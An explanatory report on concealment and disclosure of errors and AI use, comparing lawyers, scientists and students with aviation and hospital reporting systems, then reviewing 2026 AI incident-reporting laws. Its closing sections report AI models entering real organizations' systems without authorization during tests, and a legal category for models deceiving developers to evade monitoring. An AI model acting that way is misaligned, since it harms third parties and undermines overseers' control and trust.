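*The transparency dilemma*, by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, reports 13 experiments on the same question, covering supervisors, professors, analysts, artists and investment funds. In every case, people trusted those who disclosed AI use less than those who did not, whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. Schilke and Reimann think this is because evaluators see work done with AI as less legitimate. The loss of trust was smaller among evaluators who liked technology, but it did not disappear. Saying that AI had only proofread the work did not prevent it either,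 according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*.

Trust fell further when someone else revealed the AI use than when people disclosed it themselves. If exposure does twice as much damage as disclosure, keeping quiet is the better choice unless the chance of exposure is above 50%. Most AI users probably face much lower odds. According to the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less*, Schilke and Reimann suggest that the threat of exposure could encourage disclosure if organizations strictly enforced disclosure rules with tools such as AI detectors. This would require detectors that rarely accuse innocent people.

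Court sanctions could be adding to the stigma. The Ninth Circuit judges specified that the offence is signing an unchecked brief, but headlines often describe it as using AI. Belanger's full headline is about lawyers "busted for using AI", and another news site ran 404 Media's *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It*. An office worker who sees such headlines may conclude that AI use is itself disreputable. Nobody seems to have tested whether this happens.

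### People who see nothing to disclose

Some people who keep quiet about using AI would not call it hiding. For *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission*, Hwang, Wong and colleagues (2026) interviewed 41 freelancers who find work through online platforms. The largest group, 16 people, told clients about their AI use only if asked. Nine disclosed it with reassurances about their own role, eight decided case by case, five volunteered it, and three never told. Most of those who stayed silent thought that bringing it up would be unnecessary or awkward, like discussing email software with a boss, and did not fear a bad reaction.

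Many freelancers also assumed the client already knew they were using AI. In a follow-up survey, nearly two-thirds of freelancers thought clients could usually recognize AI work, but clients were much less confident. About 26% of clients expected freelancers to volunteer that they had used AI, but fewer than 9% of freelancers said they would. This is a misunderstanding about the duty to disclose, and a clear request from the client would probably solve much of it.

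Asking someone directly therefore helps to tell the motives apart. The 16 freelancers said they would tell a client who asked, but Rounds and Hersh did not give straight answers even to judges.

Hwang and colleagues collected written AI policies from clients and asked 100 freelancers how they would behave under each one. The more a policy encouraged AI, the more willing freelancers were to disclose using it. Clients who banned AI expected anyone who broke the ban to say so, but freelancers often took the ban as a reason to stay silent, because disclosure would prove they had broken it. This is fairly direct evidence that a prohibition can lead people to hide their use of AI, although the freelancers reported what they would do rather than what they actually did.

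Scientists face few of the public penalties that lawyers do, yet they rarely disclose AI use. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge in AI-assisted Academic Writing* (He and Bu, 2025) found that about 70% of 5,114 leading journals had a policy on AI, and that almost all of these policies required disclosure. He and Bu also searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found 76 that disclosed using AI to help with the writing. The share of papers with a disclosure rose from 0.01% in early 2023 to 0.43% in early 2025. By then, they estimated, about 40 papers showed statistical signs of AI use for every one that disclosed it, which implies signs of AI in about 17% of papers.

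Some of this gap probably has innocent causes. Statistical methods cannot distinguish a scientist who used AI to fix grammar from one who had it write the paper, and many authors would not think grammar fixes worth reporting. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) found that computer scientists thought disclosure was more important for research design and analysis than for writing. Their views varied too widely for the study to recommend a short list of tasks to disclose. They also thought disclosure was less necessary the more a human was involved.

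The journals' policies do not seem to have made much difference to disclosure. About 70% of journals have a policy, and two-thirds of the papers that disclosed AI use appeared in those journals, which is about what one would expect if authors ignored the policies. This comparison is crude, because some journals publish far more papers than others, and many policies may be too recent to have had an effect. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026) cautions that He and Bu did not show that policies caused the rise in disclosure.

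He and Bu suggest that authors may also worry about stricter reviews and damage to their reputations. Loi (2026), in *The Journal of Prompt Engineered (Moral) Philosophy*, argues that this pressure grows with the importance of the work. A disclosure is permanent, and it harms the author before anyone knows whether the paper will matter. Authors can underreport without lying, because they can sincerely describe an early AI draft as scaffolding that they later replaced. Loi has not measured this effect, but it would explain why disclosure remains rare even where punishment is unlikely.

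### Students and disguised text

In Gillespie and colleagues' survey, two-thirds of students had hidden their AI use or presented its output as their own, compared with 57% of employees. Most of the students were at university. Fear of punishment may explain some of the difference, since students know that cheating can lead to a failed course or worse. But teachers use essays to judge what students can do alone, so students also have more rules to break and more reason to be embarrassed about using AI. About 59% of students had used AI in ways that broke their institution's rules, and only about half said their institution had policies to guide responsible use.

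Programs known as humanizers rewrite AI text so that AI detectors will classify it as human. Using one is clearly detection avoidance, because it doesn't change how much of the work the student did. Without detectors, there would be little reason to buy one.

But some people who buy humanizers may have done nothing wrong. He and Bu warn that statistical methods can mistake the writing of non-native English speakers for AI text. A student who wrote every word could use a humanizer to guard against a false accusation, so sales of these tools would overstate how much students cheat. It is unclear how many students use them, or whether more start after a university punishes someone.

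Lawyers have less use for a humanizer, because rewording a brief does not help when a judge looks up a cited case and cannot find it. Garner expects the errors that remain in briefs to be older kinds, such as a quotation trimmed to change its meaning. He also notes that no bar survey tracks how carefully lawyers check their citations.

### Before and after a sanction

No published study seems to have measured whether people hide their AI use more after they, or someone they know of, are sanctioned. The evidence on lawyers cannot show a trend, because the lawyers in *Mata* misled the judge before there was any well-known penalty to fear, and the reviews by Feldman and Belanger cover mostly or entirely a period when sanctions were already familiar. The evidence on freelancers concerns bans rather than punishments. The evidence on science shows that most people may stay silent even when they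 face little risk of a penalty. Stigma and not feeling obliged to disclose therefore probably account for most of the silence about AI use, and fear of punishment probably matters more once someone has broken a rule or made a serious error.

Researchers could test this by adapting He and Bu's method. Some judges require lawyers to disclose AI use, and Stanford researchers have already estimated how often AI helped to write civil suits in two California counties. Comparing the disclosed rate with the estimated rate in the same court would show how much AI use goes undisclosed. If that gap widened after a judge there sanctioned a local lawyer, but not in similar courts elsewhere, the sanction probably taught people to hide their use. If AI use itself fell, lawyers had become more cautious.

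The Ninth Circuit's order allows a simpler test, because the judges punished Sethi and Rounds mainly for concealment. Researchers could use the court's files to count corrections to briefs before and after June 2026 and note how many admit that a case was invented. More admissions would suggest that the order had encouraged candor. If lawyers filed fewer corrections of any kind while a citation checker still found as many fakes in their briefs, the order would have taught them to leave their mistakes uncorrected.

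## What punishment does to error reporting in aviation and medicine

Airlines and hospitals worried about hidden mistakes long before lawyers began using chatbots, because a mistake that nobody reports can kill people later. On December 1, 1974, the crew of a TWA jet approaching Dulles airport near Washington misunderstood a controller's clearance, descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

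### How NASA's reporting system works

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses American pilots and can fine them, started a reporting scheme in 1975. Most aviation groups opposed it. According to Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, many believed the FAA had manipulated or left out data they had supplied for an earlier study of near collisions. The FAA then asked NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, to collect the reports instead. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976.

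Anyone can file a report with NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), though most reports come from aviation workers such as pilots, controllers, cabin crew and mechanics. Suppose a pilot climbs above the assigned altitude and corrects the mistake before another aircraft comes close. The pilot fills in a form with a strip at the top for a name and address. Two analysts read the report within five working days. If it describes an urgent hazard, NASA alerts whoever can fix the problem without identifying the pilot. An analyst may telephone the pilot with questions. NASA then returns the date-stamped strip to the pilot as a receipt and keeps no copy. Its staff delete any other detail that could identify someone, add selected reports to a public database and destroy the originals, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*.

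The FAA may not use the report against the pilot. It may still hear of the mistake from a controller and formally find that the pilot broke a rule. But under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or reveal a lack of competence.
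- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The pilot can prove that he or she filed the report within 10 days of the violation, or of the day when he or she learned of it or should have.

NASA passes reports of crimes to the Justice Department and reports of accidents to the federal accident investigators, with the names still attached, and the FAA learns of both. A pilot who deliberately broke a rule without committing a crime stays anonymous but can still be penalized.

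The 10-day reporting period starts when the pilot should have noticed the mistake, whereas Rule 11's safe harbor starts when an opponent complains. Pilots therefore have a reason to report errors that nobody else has seen. Courts could adopt the same starting point but not the anonymity. A fake citation in a filed brief has misled an opponent and perhaps a judge, who need a correction, while a near miss in the air usually leaves nobody who needs one.

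At first, one timely report protected everyone involved in the incident. In 1979 the head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, moved to end what he called "blanket immunity", then compromised after pilots' groups and others objected. The current rules protect only the person who files. People kept reporting after the change. NASA received about 400 reports a month in the early years and 8,841 a month in 2023, though much of that growth probably comes from changes such as online filing and airlines forwarding reports from their own schemes.

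American air traffic controllers changed their behavior more suddenly. A safety official of their union told Paylor (2007) that the FAA's air traffic organization "actually practices a blame and punishment culture". Between 2001 and 2011, controllers never sent NASA more than 1,689 reports directly in a year. A new voluntary program with its own protections collected 8,474 in 2010 alone, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. Some of these would have gone to NASA anyway, but the total was about five times the most that controllers sent NASA directly in any of those years.

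### Denmark's jump from 15 reports to 980

In 1997, Denmark's freedom of information act forced the aviation regulator to disclose the contents of incident reports that pilots had been filing for years. By 1998, according to Christensen (2007), in *Learning from Incidents*, the number of reports had fallen to half the 1996 level. Publicity may have been enough to discourage reporting, without any new penalty.

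Controllers were also not reporting cases in which aircraft came too close together, because they feared sanctions. Denmark's parliament responded with a law that took effect in August 2001. According to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024), pilots, controllers and other licence holders must report incidents and can be fined if they do not. Anyone who reports within 72 hours is safe from prosecution and discipline, and revealing the reporter's identity is an offence. The protection does not cover accidents, sabotage, substance abuse or gross negligence. Employers may still retrain a controller or remove one who is no longer competent.

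The Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004) says that Danish air traffic control received 980 reports in the first year under the law, compared with 15 the year before. Both numbers appear to be right, but they count different things. In *Drawing the Line*, a paper for the Dutch parliament, the psychologist Patrick Hudson explained that before the law, controllers reported only cases in which aircraft came too close, about 15 a year. The 980 covered every kind of incident. Reports of aircraft coming too close rose to between 40 and 50, so the like-for-like increase was about threefold, not 65-fold.

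Pilots' reports of operational incidents rose by more than 75%, according to *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper Denmark presented to ICAO, the UN's aviation agency. That increase may have been mostly a recovery. If pilots were still filing at the 1998 rate, about half the 1996 level, when the law passed, a 75% rise would have brought reports back to only about 88% of the 1996 level.

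The law clearly changed behavior, however. Controllers filed 20 reports in its first 24 hours, more than they had filed in a typical year. Because the law introduced immunity, secrecy and a fine for not reporting together, it is harder to tell which of them was responsible.

### Did reports fall after the Dutch prosecutions?

On December 10, 1998, a trainee controller at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport cleared a Delta Air Lines jet for take-off in poor visibility while a truck was towing a Boeing 747 across the runway. The Delta pilots saw the 747 and stopped in time. Investigators found ambiguous labels on a new control panel, an assistant controller whose desk had no ground radar picture, and a coach who also had to supervise the tower. Prosecutors charged the trainee, the coach and the assistant. SKYbrary's *B763, Delta Air Lines, Amsterdam Schiphol Netherlands, 1998* (2022) reports that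 a court fined the trainee and the coach about $450 each in 2001, and that a higher court found all three guilty in 2002 but imposed no penalty. Their employer, the air traffic service LVNL, felt that it should have been prosecuted instead of them, according to the Dutch Public Prosecution Service's *Report on the Aviation Symposium* (2024).

The safety researcher Sidney Dekker is among those who argue that prosecution silences people. Dekker and Laursen wrote that reports to confidential systems show "a dramatic drop, or even a complete drying-up" when courts threaten to expose the people who file them. Accounts of the Dutch case usually say that reports halved. LVNL's own chart, reproduced in CANSO's *Safety Evolution Guide*, counts reported incidents that air traffic control had caused:

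| Year | Reported incidents | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 45 | Prosecutors bring charges |
| 2001 | 36 | First convictions |
| 2002 | 26 | Appeal court finds all three guilty |
| 2003 | 27 | |
| 2004 | 45 | |

Reports fell by 42% between 2000 and 2002 and had fully recovered by 2004, two years before Dutch law protected people who report. The fall is probably real, but the numbers are small enough that chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in 30. The chart also starts in the year of the charges, so it does not show how many reports LVNL received before the charges could have discouraged reporting.

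The quality of the reports may have fallen more than their number. LVNL said that controllers reported only "comfortable" incidents and cooperated less with investigators. *What Is the Relationship Between the Increased Use of the Penal Code* (Houtman, 2009), a thesis that Dekker supervised, drew on 57 interviews and 35 questionnaires and found that willingness to report had decreased, but only "in some fields".

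In 2004 an official at Eurocontrol, the European air traffic agency, told FlightGlobal that reporting had not fallen similarly across Europe, though the agency's central reporting system was new. LVNL (2024) describes the Dutch figures as still among the few of their kind from an air traffic service. LVNL used them to lobby for legal protection, so it had an interest in how people read them.

### What a rise in reports means

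The number of reports is the number of mistakes multiplied by the share that people report. Suppose staff on a hospital ward make 100 mistakes a year and report 10% of them, or 10. A new manager cuts the mistakes to 80 and persuades staff to report 30% of them, or 24. Reports have more than doubled although the ward is safer. An inspector who saw only the number of reports might penalize the manager.

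Researchers can use several methods to judge whether a rise in reports reflects more errors or better reporting. They can look at timing, since Danish controllers did not suddenly become more careless in August 2001. They can compare minor slips, which are easy to leave out, with serious ones, which are hard to hide. If reports of minor slips increase much faster, better reporting is the likelier explanation. They can also adjust for the amount of activity. NASA's intake of reports fell by 39% in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet, so the drop is weak evidence about pilots' willingness to report.

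The best method is to count harm without relying on reports. In 2011 David Classen and colleagues had reviewers search 795 patient records from three American hospitals for signs of harm. The reviewers found 354 harmful events, while the hospitals' voluntary reporting systems had recorded 4.

Without an independent count of incidents, the cause of a rise in reports can remain unclear for years. According to the Shostack + Friends Blog's *Airline Close Calls*, The New York Times found that near misses in NASA's database had more than doubled in a decade, but could not tell whether flying had become more dangerous or pilots were reporting more.

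A fall in reports can be ambiguous too. After a Danish safety campaign in autumn 2002, reports of private aircraft entering runways without permission rose from 23 that year to 52 in 2003, then dropped to 9 by 2006. The campaign probably made pilots notice and report more incidents. The later fall was probably a real improvement, because the Danish system still received about 3,700 reports a year overall.

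### Hospitals

In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), Amy Edmondson compared medication errors in eight hospital units, expecting the best-led teams to make the fewest. Instead, units with better-rated managers and working relationships had more detected errors. She suspected that their staff were more willing to talk about mistakes. To test this, she had a researcher who knew neither the error counts nor the ratings observe the units and interview staff. His ranking of the units by openness closely matched their ranking by detected errors.

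The study covered only eight units, and nobody knew the true number of errors in each, so it does not prove that the open units were safer. But it does show that a hospital ranking its units by recorded errors could end up punishing its best managers.

Many American hospital staff expect to be punished for mistakes. The federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality collects hospitals' surveys of their staff. In its 2016 results, from 680 hospitals, only 45% of answers about whether mistakes are held against staff were favorable, the lowest score of the survey's 12 topics. More than half of respondents had reported no incidents in the past year.

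Fear does not explain most of the underreporting in hospitals, however. In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department estimated that hospitals' reporting systems had captured only 14% of the harmful events suffered by a sample of Medicare patients. For about six in ten of the events, administrators said staff had not considered them reportable. Removing penalties would do little to get those events reported.

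The most famous prosecution of an American nurse for a medical error was that of RaDonda Vaught, who told her colleagues about her mistake as soon as she realized it. In December 2017, at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, she went to fetch a sedative for a 75-year-old patient, Charlene Murphey. She overrode a safeguard on the medicine cabinet, took out a paralysing drug instead and missed several warnings, including one on the vial's cap. Murphey died. The hospital dismissed Vaught and settled with the family but did not report the error to the state as required, and regulators learned of it from an anonymous tip. In March 2022 a jury convicted Vaught of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult, and a judge later sentenced her to three years' probation. Prosecutors did not charge the hospital.

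Nurses' organizations warned that the verdict would lead staff to hide their errors. That is plausible, but good data on reporting after the verdict are hard to find. One test would be to use Classen's method of comparing hospitals' reports with the harm that reviewers find in patients' records, month by month before and after the verdict. Asking nurses whether they now feel less willing to report would not be enough. In 2024 Kentucky, Tennessee's neighbour, protected health workers from prosecution for errors that fall short of gross negligence or deliberate misconduct, so the two states could also be compared.

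### Just culture and its tests

The jury did not find Vaught guilty of reckless homicide, the more serious charge. The difference between negligence and recklessness is central to just culture, a policy that protects honest error and reserves punishment for worse conduct. The British psychologist James Reason described it as an atmosphere of trust in which people are encouraged to share safety information but know which behavior is unacceptable. He rejected a "no-blame" policy because it does not deal with people who knowingly and repeatedly take dangerous risks. In his experience, organizations that test whether an action deserves blame find that only about 10% of the actions contributing to bad events do.

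David Marx, an American safety consultant, sorted behavior into four types, which the Global Aviation Information Network describes. The examples below apply them to a lawyer working with an AI-written draft.

| Behavior | Meaning | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human error | An unintended slip | Checks 20 citations but misreads one | Support the person and fix the process |
| Negligence | Missing a risk one should have seen | Does not know that chatbots invent cases | Training, no punishment |
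| Recklessness | Consciously ignoring an obvious, unjustified risk | Knows the risk but files without checking | Discipline |
| Intentional violation | Knowing the result and going ahead | Files a case known to be fake | Discipline, perhaps prosecution |

Marx later put more weight on "at-risk behavior", meaning shortcuts whose danger people no longer notice or wrongly think is justified. He recommends coaching people who take these shortcuts.

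A just culture would not punish criminal negligence, the basis of Vaught's homicide conviction, because it means failing to see a risk rather than ignoring it. Rule 11 is also stricter than just culture, because it allows judges to sanction a lawyer who sincerely believed fake citations were real.

Reason decides individual cases by asking a series of questions. Did the person intend the harm? Were they under the influence of drugs or alcohol? Did they knowingly break a procedure, and was that procedure workable? Would a well-motivated colleague with the same training have done the same thing? Have they done this before?

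The question about the colleague is called the substitution test. It protects people who have been set up to fail, such as the Schiphol trainee with the ambiguous panel. It works less well where carelessness is normal. None of the five lawyers who signed the defective briefs in Kansas checked the citations, so any of them could say that a colleague would have done the same. Reason's foresight test largely solves this problem. The test is whether the person knowingly did something that an average colleague would recognize as making a serious error more likely, and signing an unread brief easily meets that description.

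### Who draws the line

Even if the tests are good, the people applying them usually already know what went wrong. Hudson points out that people who know the outcome overestimate how easy it was to foresee, and tend to blame an individual's character rather than the circumstances. Prosecutors and judges are as prone to this as anyone else.

Employers may set the threshold for punishment too low. Alaska Airlines described its error reporting scheme as non-punitive but kept the right to discipline an employee whose "series of errors" showed a lack of care. It defined a series as "anything over one". New Zealand's aviation regulator tried to punish only recklessness, but the country's law also made carelessness an offence. The regulator believed this was why many people still hesitated to report.

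Hudson proposed that aviation professionals and prosecutors together write a list of unacceptable acts, such as working drunk or deliberately taking dangerous risks. People would then know the rules before anything went wrong, and would find them easier to accept because their own profession had helped to write them. Prosecutors need to be involved because a profession might be too easy on itself. The Dutch now do something similar. Prosecutors meet the aviation industry four times a year to discuss real cases, and LVNL says that, as of 2024, there had been no prosecutions in commercial aviation for more than ten years.

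Hudson says there is no evidence that the threat of prosecution makes aviation professionals more careful, but this does not show that the threat has no such effect. The American Law Institute, a body of legal scholars and practitioners, argued in 1962 that the prospect of punishment gives people an extra motive to think before they act. This argument seems weak for a slip of the hand, which nobody chooses, but it is stronger for lawyers who have days to decide whether to look up a case.

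### Punishing silence

A country can protect people who report and still punish those who do not, as Denmark does. In 2004 Britain required pilots, engineers and controllers to report dangerous incidents within 96 hours, and its regulator promised not to prosecute inadvertent breaches that it learned of only through those reports, unless they involved gross negligence. The European Union has since adopted the same combination, as the Dutch Public Prosecution Service's *Instruction on the investigation and prosecution of civil aviation occurrences* (2020) explains, and partly modelled its rule on the Dutch one.

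A duty to report mistakes works better when someone else could discover them, because it is hard to enforce when only the person who made the mistake knows about it. Flight recorders and railway signals log some events automatically, so a pilot or train driver who says nothing may well be found out. American paper mills report their own pollution even though the reports can lead to fines, perhaps because regulators can also take samples. In Denmark a pilot may report what a controller did wrong, and the controller is protected only if he or she reports it too. Each therefore has a reason to report without waiting to see whether the other will.

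Safety can also improve without more reporting. FlightGlobal described an independent study for Eurocontrol that found European air traffic control had improved in every respect except incident reporting and data sharing. Eurocontrol blamed the poor reporting on the lack of legal protection in most countries, but compliance with its safety requirements had still risen markedly. Regulators there could inspect air traffic services directly, whereas those enforcing the new duties to report AI incidents may have to rely much more on what companies tell them.

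## Reporting AI incidents: the new laws and the first disclosures

AI developers are beginning to face reporting duties like those of airlines and air traffic services. California's took effect in January 2026 and New York's starts in January 2027, while the European Union's will cover little before December 2027. Between July and September 2026, four of the largest AI companies disclosed that their models had entered outside organizations' computer systems during security tests. The two state laws probably would not have required any of the companies to report these incidents.

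### What developers must report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, covers companies that train frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) without permission, and a person dies or is hurt as a result.
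- The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is hurt.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and does harm. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. The model must also have helped to make a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.
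- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

Apart from a billion-dollar loss, then, an event that hurts nobody is reportable only if the model deceived its developer.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses the same four categories. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026. The law firm Cooley's comparison, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), shows how much of that version lawmakers copied from SB 53. Lawmakers also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

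The EU AI Act's *Article 73* has a much lower threshold. Providers must report even a single death, serious harm to someone's health, to property or to the environment, a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights. But the article applies only to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The provider may send an incomplete report first and finish it later. It must also investigate, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes.

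| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Shorter deadlines | 24 hours if someone faces imminent death or serious injury | Same as California | 10 days for a death; 2 days for disrupted infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | National regulators or the EU's AI Office |
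| What the public sees | Anonymized yearly summary from 2027 | Anonymized yearly summary from 2028 | AI Office enforcement decisions, with names |
| Maximum fine for silence | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, if higher, under the AI Office; otherwise national rules |
| Bar on using a report against the company | None | None | None |
| Whistleblowers | Specific protections | General state law only | EU whistleblower directive |

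Both states require every frontier developer to report incidents, but their attorneys general can seek these fines only from companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

### When the European duty starts

The European Union amended the AI Act in July 2026 to postpone the chapter that defines high-risk systems. That chapter now applies from December 2, 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products. The amendment does not name Article 73, which requires incident reporting, among the postponed provisions, so the duty formally began on August 2, 2026, but there is hardly anything to report until a system can legally count as high-risk. Pinsent Masons' *Rules on ‘high-risk’ AI to be delayed under EU ‘omnibus’ deal* accordingly lists incident reporting among the duties that moved to late 2027.

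The act will cover a system already on the market at the new start date only if its maker later changes the design significantly or if the system is meant for public authorities. Suppliers to public authorities have until August 2030 to comply. A company that launched a hiring tool in November 2027 and never significantly changed its design might never have to report an incident.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models come under a different part of the act. Many of them signed a code of practice that explains how to comply, but Meta declined. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, signatories promise to report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. They also promise to send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The code covers serious cybersecurity breaches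 as well as deaths, so it is the rule most likely to have applied to the 2026 intrusions.

### Using a report against the company that files it

Denmark's aviation law penalizes failure to report an incident and protects the person who reports one. The AI laws also penalize failure to report, but they do not protect the company that reports. In New York, the office that receives a report must consider passing it to the attorney general, who brings the cases for fines. California's officials may pass reports to the governor, the legislature and the federal government. The European regulator has to act on a report within seven days and can order a dangerous product off the market.

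The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) lists early detection of risks and accountability as aims of the European reporting duty. Those aims conflict when a company decides whether an ambiguous event counts as an incident.

The fines are a weak reason to report. An incident may also show that a developer broke its own published safety framework, which is a separate violation in both states. A developer that reports such an incident in California risks one fine of up to $1 million. If it stays silent and the state finds out, it risks two. A developer that expected the maximum fines would save money on average by staying silent if the chance of discovery was below 50%. In New York the second violation could cost $3 million, which would lower that threshold to 25%.

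$1 million is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company that could have to pay it. A developer has more to fear from how officials use the information, since the federal government forced one company to withdraw its two most advanced models in June 2026.

All three laws also favor companies that do not look for incidents. California's deadline runs from the day a developer discovers the incident. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), it runs from when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that one has happened, and the European deadline runs from when the provider becomes aware of it. The FAA's deadline for pilots runs from when the pilot noticed or should have noticed, so a pilot gains nothing by not looking. A regulator could adopt that standard for AI, but it would need to know which checks a careful developer runs. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency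 Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar "enforcement gap" in rules on disclosing training data, where regulators have few ways to check what companies tell them.

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) also preserves a developer's right to argue that another person or factor caused the harm, which is a reasonable defence when true. But incident reports are exempt from public disclosure, so if a developer blames a contractor or user in one, they might never find out or get to reply.

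No report filed under SB 53 seems to have become public. The first official summary is due from January 2027, and a low count would be hard to interpret. The law defines incidents so narrowly that a year with no reports might only mean that no model injured anyone or deceived its developer. It could also mean that companies did not look for incidents or did not report them. The state could make the summary more useful by also publishing how many developers the law covered and how many questions they asked about borderline cases.

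### Four companies' disclosures

OpenAI disclosed first, announcing in July 2026 that one of its advanced models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during internal testing. Anthropic then reviewed about 141,000 of its own test runs. On July 30 it announced three incidents in which one of its Claude models had reached the internet during a cybersecurity test and gained unauthorized access to a real organization's systems, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says AI models accessed systems of 3 real organizations during testing*. Neither Anthropic nor the three organizations had noticed at the time, as GovTech's *Anthropic Discloses Three Unauthorized AI Cyber Intrusions* reports, so only Anthropic could have told the public.

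In August, CNN reported that a Meta model had also entered another company's systems during testing. In September, The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems. Meta and Google confirmed the events. By September 9, Anthropic had disclosed a fourth case. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) explained that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had behaved recklessly by discounting evidence that the systems were real. It found no attempt at concealment.

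The public accounts mention no deaths or injuries and nothing close to $1 billion in damage, so only the deception category in SB 53 could have covered these events. If the models did not deceive their developers, California did not require a report.

OpenAI's announcement did what safety reporting is supposed to do, because it led Anthropic to check its own tests and find similar failures. The TWA crew that crashed near Dulles in 1974 had received no such warning. Anthropic also reported how many runs it reviewed. It found three incidents in 141,000 runs, or about one in 47,000, though a single incident may have involved several runs. Without the number of tests, a list of companies that have disclosed intrusions is a poor guide to whose models misbehave most, since a company that never reviewed its tests would have nothing to disclose.

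### What the disclosures cost

Bad press was the most visible consequence. Headlines said that Meta's and Google's models had "hacked" companies, and GovTech wrote of "unauthorized AI cyber intrusions" by Anthropic's models. OpenAI probably received some extra coverage for disclosing first, since Fox Business recounted OpenAI's breach in its story about Anthropic. Companies that disclosed later could present their cases as part of an industry-wide problem, but their disclosures also kept the story in the news.

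No court or regulator seems to have penalized any of the four companies for the intrusions. American computer-crime law punishes intentional unauthorized access, and intent would be hard to prove against testers who thought the model was in a simulation. The affected organizations could still sue over any damage. Anthropic did not name the three organizations affected in its case, so outsiders cannot easily check whether any of them has sued.

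Captain Compliance's trade blog post *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* reports that Anthropic also voluntarily stopped outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models for a time and briefly paused some internal testing. It later resumed the outside tests with stricter requirements for the organizations that run them.

The companies were treated more leniently than the lawyers who filed invented citations. A lawyer who failed to check a brief might pay $3,000 and have a judge publish an order about it, while companies whose test setups let models into strangers' networks apparently paid no fine. Part of the difference is justified, because Anthropic at least reported events nobody had noticed, whereas most sanctioned lawyers admitted their errors only after someone else found them. Part of it also comes from the rules, because a judge has clear authority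 over a brief, but no American agency has an equally clear duty to penalize a company for an accident during testing.

### An order under unsettled rules

The most severe government action against an AI developer in 2026 came before any of these disclosures, so it cannot have been a response to them. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls, the rules on what American companies may supply to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, its most advanced models at the time. Anthropic described the order as a directive "to suspend all access" to them. Access returned on July 1.

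The government had not published a licensing rule that Anthropic could have followed. A June executive order called for a "voluntary framework" under which federal agencies could examine top models for up to 30 days before release, but disclaimed any licensing requirement. OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model that year, but at the government's request. An October 2026 analysis by Lawfare, a website on national security law, called the result a licensing system in practice. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

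One developer received an order and another a request. The difference may have been justified, since the models may have posed different risks and some of the evidence may be secret. But without published criteria, outsiders cannot tell whether it was selective enforcement. Other developers learned from the June order that the government can act suddenly, but they learned little about what to avoid, whereas lawyers who read about a fine for a fake citation know to look up cases.

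The order also gives companies a rational reason to hesitate before reporting incidents. California can fine a company at most $1 million per violation for failing to report. Losing its best models for 19 days would cost a large developer far more, and a confidential report can legally reach the federal government. Anthropic nevertheless disclosed its three incidents four weeks after its models came back.

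State reporting duties are unsettled. Cooley noted in March 2026 that the White House was urging Congress to override state AI laws. Both SB 53 and the RAISE Act let a developer follow a federal reporting rule instead of the state's if the state has accepted it as equivalent or stricter.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Companies can also discourage their own employees from reporting. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports that the three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak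 said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI models, and that talking to METR was his job.

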